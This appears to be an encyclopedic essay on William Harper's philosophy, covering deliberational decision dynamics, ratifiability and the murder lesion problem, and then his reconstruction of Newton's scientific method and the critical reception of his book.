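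In Skyrms's model, an undecided agent assigns a probability to each act she might end up doing. She calculates the expected utility of each act and of her present state of indecision, which is the average of the acts' utilities weighted by those probabilities. She then shifts some probability towards acts that are better than this average and calculates again. One version, the Darwin rule, is

new P(X) = old P(X) × U(X) / U(present state)

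If the players' starting probabilities and rules are common knowledge, each player can also work through the other's calculations and update their credences about what the other will do. Skyrms showed that both players' states stop changing exactly when those states form a Nash equilibrium.

Harper granted that the Darwin rule can choose sensibly between equilibria. In a game he based on Puccini's opera *Gianni Schicchi*, one player can comply with a threat or defy it, and the other can carry out the threat and leave himself worse off, or back down. In one equilibrium the threat works, but from almost any starting point the rule leads the first player to defy the threat and the second to back down. Harper also thought this was the rational outcome.

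His counterexample was a game from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Player 1 chooses A, L or R. A ends the game. Otherwise player 2 chooses l or r without knowing whether player 1 chose L or R. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| L | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
| R | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |

Suppose each player starts with equal probabilities. For player 1, A is worth 0.6, while L and R are each worth 0.5, so her present state is worth 0.533. The Darwin rule raises the probability of A from 1/3 to 1/3 × 0.6/0.533 = 0.375 and lowers L and R to 0.3125 each. Player 2 does equally well from l and r as long as L and R are equally likely, so he keeps each at one half. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of A against L by 1.2, and after 20 rounds A has a probability of about 0.95. Deliberation converges on player 1 choosing A and player 2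 giving l and r equal probability, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Ratifiability gives a different answer. If player 1 assumes she will play R, she expects r and a payoff of 0.2, and A would be better. If she assumes L, she expects l and a payoff of 1, the most she could get. If she assumes A, she must compare it with L by asking what player 2 would do if he unexpectedly got to move. Harper argued that he would look for a strategy that a rational player could have chosen. A rational player could not have chosen R or any mixture that gives R a chance, so he would conclude that she had played L and reply with l. L would therefore have given her 1, which makes A unratifiable and leaves (L, l) as the only solution.

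The argument requires a lot of player 2, who must treat player 1's unexpected move as a deliberate choice of L and not as a slip. If he thought L and R equally likely slips, he would be indifferent between l and r, and A would be safe. Harper assumes that players still believe in each other's rationality after a surprise, while Skyrms assumes that they start from even odds, though someone who had thought about the game might not. Neither assumption is obviously true of real players, but Harper's is closer to what game theorists mean by a solution for rational players.

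Harper also objected to how players learn in the model. Jeffrey's rule seems the natural way for a player to revise her credences about her opponent when the probabilities of her own acts change. When Harper applied it to two successive rounds of the Puccini game, it required a conditional probability of 1.2, which is impossible.

Skyrms had meanwhile developed another model, in which players treat each round of deliberation as an observation and learn from the frequencies. It also leads to A from equal starting probabilities. But Harper conceded that Skyrms's general results about such players could be used to reach (L, l). These players can settle only at Nash equilibria, so one can delete R, which is not part of any equilibrium. Without R, l is never worse than r and sometimes better, and Skyrms had proved that such players give no probability to a strategy like r. Without r, L yields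 1 and A yields 0.6. Harper also found some support for dynamic models in a game where Skyrms had shown that an evolutionary rule behaves chaotically. At Harper's request, Skyrms ran the learning rule on this game, and it went straight to an equilibrium.

### Egan's murder lesion

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan revived the problem of unstable choices with an example meant to refute causal theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She is a good shot and thinks she would hit him, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that inclines them to murder and spoils their aim. Under causal theory, it seems she should shoot, because she starts out confident that she has no lesion. Egan thought shooting would be clearly irrational.

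Harper's 2022 chapter examines the philosopher James Joyce's version of the example, in which Alfred is a despot. Hitting Alfred is worth 10, missing −30 and not shooting 0. One person in five has the lesion. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit. At first, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so if the agent became sure she would shoot, shooting would be worth about −17.

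Joyce argued that under causal theory the agent should not act on the first figure she calculates. Her inclination to shoot is evidence she already has about the lesion, and ignoring it would be like taking another card at blackjack without looking at her hand. She should recalculate until there is nothing more to learn, which happens when her credence in the lesion is 0.25. Both acts are then worth 0, and she may choose either.

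Harper asked Sona Ghosh to run the calculations. With 30 added to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, the Darwin rule settled after 164 rounds on a credence of 0.25 in the lesion and a probability of about 0.32 for shooting. When Ghosh started with a credence of 0.7 or more in the lesion, the agent ended up certain not to shoot. This is because above 0.6, even people who don't shoot have more than a 25% chance of having the lesion, so not shooting is ratifiable and the instability disappears. With the original figures, another rule, based on John Nash's work, never settled, and the probability of shooting jumped back and forth between about 7% and 86%.

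Skyrms suggested damping the jumps, which made the process converge, and contributed two proofs to the chapter. The proofs cover any choice between two acts in which each act looks worse as the agent becomes surer of doing it, and the two are equally good at only one probability, x*, of doing the first. If she changes her mind smoothly and always towards the better act, her probability of doing the first act rises whenever it is below x* and falls whenever it is above, so its squared distance from x* keeps shrinking. If she moves in steps, she may overshoot forever, so Skyrms had her shrink her steps by a fixed fraction each time she completes a cycle. She then converges on x*, either because she eventually stays on one side and closes in on it, or because she keeps crossing it with steps that shrink to nothing.

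Joyce had written the value of each option as an average of its values given each decision the agent might make: to shoot, not to shoot or to randomize. Ghosh solved the resulting equations for the probabilities of those decisions and wrongly concluded that the agent must be certain to randomize, although all three options have the same value. Randomizing is itself 9/28 shooting and 19/28 not shooting, so its equation is the same mixture of the other two and adds no constraint. Any probability of randomizing from 0 to 1 therefore satisfies the equations. Ghosh noticed that changing one coefficient in the thirteenth decimal place moved the answer from 1 to 0, as one would expect when equations have no unique solution.

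Harper gave this result as one of his reasons for not abandoning ratifiability. He had also considered a challenge from Ahmed, in which the man in Damascus has no coin and someone offers to sell him one. Under causal theory, he should refuse at any price, which Ahmed called absurd. Joyce replied that once the man has finished deliberating, he gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, so buying the coin would not improve his chances. Harper wrote that Joyce's arguments had persuaded him "to consider backing off" from ratifiability. His remaining reservation was that he would still be unwilling simply to pick a city if Death predicted perfectly. This is striking from a founder of causal theory because it is close to the one-boxer's reason for leaving the $1,000 behind.

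### The collapse lemma

Egan's diagnosis was that an agent should use the views about cause and effect that she expects to have once she has acted. Melissa Fusco, in the same volume, examined what happens if she does. In place of P(A □→ S), the agent would use P(A □→ S|A), her credence that S would follow if she did A, given that she does it. Gibbard and Harper had assumed that when A is true, A □→ S is true exactly when S is. So

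P(A □→ S|A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S|A)

This is the probability that evidential theory uses. Egan's repair therefore turns causal theory into evidential theory and recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, though Egan himself favoured taking two. Gibbard and Harper had noted the equation in 1978 but had not seen it as a threat. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco had earlier proved a similar result for Lewis's version of causal theory, which uses chances.

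Fusco did not think the lemma answered Egan's argument, because an agent who ignores what her act will teach her can end up worse off. In one of her examples, Mary posts Alfred a bomb, and the lesion makes people write the wrong address. Success is worth 1,000 and failure −1,000. Before posting it, Mary is 90% sure she would get the address right, so posting the bomb has an expected value of 800. After posting it, she is only 25% sure she got the address right, so the expected value falls to −500. She would then gladly give up 100 to have someone intercept the bomb, although she could have stayed at 0 by doing nothing.

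Fusco defended causal decision theory by comparing the agent to a messenger who writes to her own future self. A messenger's past reliability is no reason to trust a signal she sent for a purpose other than reporting the truth. Likewise, Fusco argued, an agent need not regard her credences after acting as better than her present ones. This argument is more convincing for Newcomb's problem than for the lesion case, because Mary's shooting is a symptom of the lesion whatever her purpose, and a doctor who knew the statistics would take it as one.

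In his reply in the volume, Gibbard finds a different error in Egan's proposal. It judges each act by the credences one would have after doing that act, but two acts must be compared using the same credences. Harper's definition of ratifiability meets this requirement, because U_X(X) and U_X(X') both start from the assumption that one does X. When the credences are held fixed, taking both boxes is better in Newcomb's problem whatever they are, but in Death in Damascus the better act depends on them. Gibbard admired the work Harper, Ghosh and Skyrms had done on such cases but said he was "baffled about what to say about decision instability".

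## What did Harper say Newton's scientific method was, and how well does his account hold up?

Harper was still developing his views on ratifiability when he began the project that occupied much of his later career. In early 1982 he was due to speak at a conference on confirmation at Wayne State University, alongside Clark Glymour and Dan Garber. He had several times heard the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defend himself against realists such as Glymour, who believe more of what successful theories imply about unobservable things. Van Fraassen argued that he was only being more cautious, since a stronger theory must be less secure. According to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, Harper had objected from the audience that Newton's unification of Galileo's and Kepler's results looked like a counterexample. He decided to work out the details for his Wayne State talk, titled something like "Security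 through strength", and so read Newton's argument closely for the first time.

Van Fraassen was right if security means probability. A theory that entails Kepler's laws and much else can't be more probable than Kepler's laws alone, because the laws are true whenever the theory is. Harper needed a different sense of security. A measured value can also be secure because new evidence is unlikely to change it much, and a stronger theory can help by making more kinds of evidence relevant to the same quantity.

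### More than prediction

In *Isaac Newton's Scientific Method*, Harper (2011) reconstructed the argument of Book III of the *Principia*, where Newton infers universal gravity from the motions of planets and moons. He contrasted Newton's practice with the hypothetico-deductive method, which tests a theory by deducing predictions from it and comparing them with observation. When a prediction fails, a scientist who uses only this method learns that something in the theory is wrong, but not what to change or by how much.

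Harper held that Newton's ideal of empirical success required more than predicting phenomena. Varied phenomena also had to give accurate, agreeing measurements of the quantities that explain them. To get such measurements, Newton turned theoretical questions into ones that observation could answer. He proved from his laws of motion that certain features of an orbit depend systematically on features of the force, so he could infer the force from the orbit. Harper called this theory-mediated measurement.

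Newton then accepted the results provisionally, as exactly or very nearly true, and used them to guide further research. A rival idea that was merely compatible with the data gave him no reason to abandon those results. *Newton and the ideal of exegetical success* (Biener 2016) explains that followers of Descartes could not cast doubt on gravity just by suggesting that a vortex of fine matter might carry the planets round. They needed a vortex theory that was better at yielding measurements that agreed with each other.

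A simple case is the direction of the force on a planet. Kepler had found that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton proved that this happens exactly when the force on the planet points at the sun. If the line swept out area at an increasing rate, the force would point somewhat ahead of the sun, and if the rate were decreasing, somewhat behind it.

### Measuring the exponent

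Newton measured how the force weakens with distance in a similar way. A planet on a circular orbit of radius R and period T accelerates towards the sun at 4π²R/T². If the planets' periods vary as some power s of their distances, so that T ∝ R^s, then

acceleration ∝ R / R^(2s) = R^(1 − 2s)

Kepler's value for s was 3/2, which gives R^(−2), an inverse-square law. If s had been 1.6, the force would have varied as R^(−2.2), and if it had been 1.4, as R^(−1.8). Newton could have calculated the exponent of the force law from any of these values, whereas someone testing a guess that the force was inverse-square would have learned only whether the guess was right.

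Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, used modern data to show how closely the planets agree. They took each planet's acceleration and used the inverse-square law to work out what it would be at seven times the earth's distance from the sun. In units of the earth's distance per year squared, the results are:

| Mercury | Venus | Earth | Mars | Jupiter | Saturn |
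|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8060 | 0.8055 | 0.8057 | 0.8060 | 0.8069 | 0.8120 |

The first five differ by less than 0.2%, and Saturn's figure is about 0.8% above the earth's.

Newton could also measure the exponent from a single orbit. The apsides of an orbit are its nearest and farthest points from the central body. He showed that if the apsides of a nearly circular orbit advance by p degrees per revolution, the force varies as 1/R^x, where

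x = 3 − (360 / (360 + p))²

If the apsides don't move, p is 0 and x is exactly 2. The planets' apsides barely move, so each orbit on its own gives a value of x very close to the one Newton got by comparing the planets' periods.

The moon is more difficult. Its apsides advance by about 3°3′, or 3.05°, per revolution, so

x = 3 − (360 / 363.05)² ≈ 2.0167

Newton kept 2 as a first approximation and treated the excess as information about another force, the pull of the sun.

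He had independent support for this from what he called the moon test. In modern figures, the moon is about 60 earth radii away and accelerates towards the earth at about 0.00272 metres per second squared. An inverse-square force would be 60², or 3,600, times stronger at the earth's surface, which gives about 9.8 metres per second squared. That is the acceleration of falling bodies, which Newton knew from pendulum experiments. An exponent of 2.0167 would give about 10.5, or 7% too high.

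Biener says Newton showed that the sun's pull accounts for the moon's extra advance. This gives Newton a little too much credit, because the calculation in the *Principia* yields only about half of it. In the 1740s the mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity to account for the rest, then found in 1749 that a better calculation of the sun's effect was enough. Harper called this way of working a method of successive approximations, in which departures from one model become data for the next. The moon is a good example of this method, but for some sixty years nobody could be sure whether the missing half was due to the sun's pull or was evidence against the law.

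An old objection, associated with the physicist Pierre Duhem, is that Newton can't have derived universal gravity from Kepler's laws because it contradicts them. If every body attracts every other, the planets disturb one another and Kepler's laws are not exactly true. In *Newton's Classic Deductions from Phenomena* (1990), Harper argued that the resulting corrections to Kepler's laws do not undermine Newton's original inferences. He seems right, because Newton's theorems also work for approximations, so if the periods nearly follow Kepler's rule, the force is nearly inverse-square.

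### Stein's challenge

At one of Harper's lectures, the philosopher Howard Stein asked what we could learn from six planets about distances from the Sun that none of them reaches. Someone could propose a law that matches the inverse-square law at the planets' distances but differs greatly from it in between. The planetary data would fit both laws equally well.

Myrvold and Harper used this question to show the limits of choosing theories by statistics alone. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober had recommended the Akaike Information Criterion, which gives each family of curves a score:

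AIC = −2 × (log-likelihood of its best-fitting curve) + 2 × (number of adjustable parameters)

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the data, and the best curve is the one with the lowest score on the criterion. The penalty for extra parameters counts against curves that fit the random errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern. But the theorem behind the criterion is about how well a curve would fit new data from the same experiment. A fourth-degree polynomial relating the planets' periods to their distances can fit new observations of the same six planets very well and still be badly wrong at the distances between them.

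Myrvold and Harper replied to Stein that the six accelerations are all measurements of a single field of force around the sun and agree with one another, which justifies extending the law to other distances. The polynomial's coefficients have no such causal meaning, and Stein's rival law has no equally good measurements of its own.

But agreement among the estimates isn't enough to reject the rival law. Suppose that law makes the force at seven times the earth's distance five times stronger than Newton's does. If we use it to convert the planets' accelerations, we get six estimates that agree with one another just as well, all five times higher than Newton's. A better reason to reject the rival is that no observation measures the size of its bump, while two kinds of observation measure Newton's exponent.

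Halley's comet eventually provided direct evidence. Its orbit runs from about 0.58 to 35 times the earth's distance from the sun, and Clairaut successfully predicted its return in 1759. Myrvold and Harper held that astronomers had been entitled to dismiss laws like Stein's well before then.

### Mercury and dark energy

Thomas Kuhn had suggested that when scientists adopt a revolutionary new theory, they also change their standards for judging theories. Harper argued against this in *Newton's Methodology* (2006), a talk at the Perimeter Institute, saying that Einstein's theory of gravity met Newton's own standard better than Newton's theory did. He developed the point in *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2007).

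A planet's perihelion is the point of its orbit closest to the sun. Mercury's advances by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the other planets can explain, and general relativity accounts for the difference, as *Einstein's perihelion formula and its generalization* (2025) recounts. By Newton's formula, an exponent of about 2.00000016 in the law of gravity, instead of 2, would produce those 43 arcseconds, and in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this change. But the same exponent would add about 140 arcseconds per century to the advance of the moon's apsides. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the moon's motion well enough to rule that out, so Hall's change could account for Mercury only by giving up the agreement between the exponents measured from Mercury and the moon.

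Einstein needed no such adjustment. In his theory, the extra advance depends on the strength of the sun's gravity, the speed of light, and the size and shape of the orbit. One can therefore calculate the strength of the sun's gravity from the 43 arcseconds, and the result agrees with the value from the planets' periods.

Mercury later posed a problem for Einstein too. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke reported that the sun is slightly flattened, enough to cause three or four of the 43 arcseconds. If so, general relativity predicted too much. Physicists tested general relativity against rivals such as Dicke's using general frameworks in which different phenomena measure the same parameters. Harper saw this as an example of Newton's method.

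Some of Newton's evidence still counts in those frameworks. He used pendulums, the moon and Jupiter's satellites to show that a body's weight is proportional to its mass. Myrvold and Harper pointed out that these results and modern laser measurements of the moon's distance all limit the value of the same parameter, which would be zero if general relativity is right.

This is a strong reply to Kuhn on gravity, though the history of one field can't show that scientific standards never change. Harper also used it to defend the idea that science progresses. Philosophers often argue that because so many successful past theories turned out to be false, we have little reason to think today's are close to a final truth. Harper replied that science can progress without moving towards a final theory. By Newton's standard, a new theory improves on the old one if it yields better measurements.

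Harper applied the same standard to dark energy, cosmologists' name for whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. He and Dylan Gault gave talks on the subject, and the title of one of Harper's 2012 talks describes its change "from Wild Hypothesis to Accepted Background". According to the abstract in Penn Philosophy's *William Harper on Isaac Newton* (2014), the support for dark energy came from measurements that agreed. Astronomers can infer the amount of dark energy from the brightness of distant exploding stars and from patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe.

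Such agreement shows how much dark energy there is, but not what it is. Measurements in cosmology also don't always agree. For years, observations of nearby supernovae gave a present expansion rate for the universe about 8% higher than the one cosmologists derived from the microwave background. By Harper's standard, this disagreement is a failure for the standard model of cosmology, though perhaps an informative one, like the moon's extra advance.

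### Was it Newton's own method?

The American Philosophical Society awarded the book its 2014 Patrick Suppes Prize in Philosophy of Science and presented the prize in Philadelphia on 25 April. The Society praised Harper for showing how Newton moved back and forth between new data and new estimates of theoretical quantities. It also praised the book's detail and said nobody had applied modern statistics so thoroughly to Newton's astronomy. Suppes chaired the selection committee. Its members included van Fraassen, whose argument had prompted the project, and Sober, whose views on statistics Harper had criticized.

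The statistics are also one of the book's weaker points. Harper calculated margins of error for the moon test with Student's t-distribution, a standard tool for small samples. He applied it to four estimates of how far a body falls in one second at Paris and six estimates of the moon's distance. Guicciardini (2013), in *Essay Review of William L. Harper, Isaac Newton's Scientific Method*, objected that this method assumes equally reliable measurements, such as repeated runs of one experiment. The four Paris estimates came from different experimenters, who had each published a single best value without indicating its error. Guicciardini allowed that the margins might still be close enough for Harper's purpose, but he thought they suggest a precision Newton didn't have, since Newton could seldom say how far off his approximations were.

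The historian Richard Westfall had gone further and accused Newton of fudging the moon data to make the agreement look better. Harper disagreed in a 2002 talk titled "Exaggerated Precision yes, fudging no".

Guicciardini admired the book but found it extremely difficult to read. He pointed out that I. B. Cohen and George Smith had already described Newton's use of successive approximations, and he thought Harper's original contribution was his careful reconstruction of the argument for gravity. Smith, who had written a paper on Newton with Harper in 1995, commented on the book alongside Nick Huggett and David Marshall Miller in *On Newton's method* (2013), a symposium in the journal *Metascience*, and Harper responded. Biener recommends Smith's contribution on how to determine the masses of the sun and planets, which Biener calls a thorny issue.

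Reviewing Harper's *Isaac Newton's Scientific Method* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Rynasiewicz (2013) thought Harper got "very much right" but neglected history. Newton revised the *Principia* over some forty years, and Harper worked from the third edition without asking why the text had changed.

Rynasiewicz's main example is Newton's Rule 3, which says that if a quality can't be increased or decreased, and belongs to every body we can experiment on, we should take it to belong to all bodies. Newton invoked the rule only once in the *Principia*, to argue that everything on or near the earth has weight. According to Rynasiewicz, Newton was attacking theories in which a weightless fine matter pushes bodies down. Harper took the rule to be about bodies far from the earth, and used it at steps where Newton hadn't. This difference matters for understanding what Newton intended, but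 it does little damage to the argument, since Rynasiewicz allows that Newton perhaps should have used the rule at one of those steps.

He also raised a logical problem about the moon test. Harper said that the moon and falling bodies give agreeing measurements of one quantity, the strength of the earth's gravity. But at that stage Newton still had to show that the force on the moon is gravity, so he couldn't assume that both measurements were of the same quantity. This is a fair criticism of Harper's wording, but Newton had another argument. If the force on the moon reached down to the earth and was distinct from gravity, both forces would act on bodies here, and they would fall twice as fast as they do.

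Their disagreement about absolute space is harder to settle. Harper emphasized that Newton measured masses to decide whether the earth or the sun is at the centre of the world. For example, comparing the sun's pull on the planets with Jupiter's pull on its moons shows that the sun is about 1,050 times as massive as Jupiter. Such figures imply that the sun stays close to the solar system's centre of mass, while the planets travel round it. Newton also supposed that this centre is at rest. Harper thought Newton's solution didn't depend on this, but Rynasiewicz replied that people in the seventeenth century were asking which bodies truly move, and that motion relative to a centre of mass doesn't answer that question.

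Harper is right that Newton did not need to appeal to absolute rest to reject both traditional systems. The earth and the sun both accelerate, so neither can stay at rest unless an outside force accelerates the whole solar system in a way that exactly compensates. Rynasiewicz has the stronger case about Newton's own opinion, because Newton wrote that the idea of the whole system drifting uniformly was "hardly to be admitted".

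Biener accepted most of Harper's account of what Newton did, but doubted that Newton's stated rules describe it. Rule 4 tells scientists to keep well-supported results until new phenomena correct them. Harper read it as a statement of the method of successive approximations. Biener traced it to Newton's exchange with Roger Cotes, the editor of the Principia's second edition, about whether one may generalize from known cases to unknown ones. Henry Pemberton, who edited the edition in which the rule first appeared, also took it to be about simple induction.

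Newton's first two rules tell scientists to admit no more causes than they need and to assign the same causes to the same effects. Harper justified Newton's use of them in the moon test on the grounds that combining the moon data with the pendulum data makes the estimate of the earth's gravity more stable, meaning less likely to change when new measurements come in. Newton himself justified the rules by his belief that God made nature simple. Biener also noticed that Harper's stability calculations seem to bring back the probabilities that Harper had wanted to keep out of Newton's reasoning.

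Newton's rules changed a good deal between 1687 and 1726, but the way he argued for gravity stayed largely the same. Biener suggested that Newton may have understood his method only gradually, and perhaps never completely. That would count against Harper's view that Newton followed the method knowingly, but not against Harper's claim that the method was a good one.
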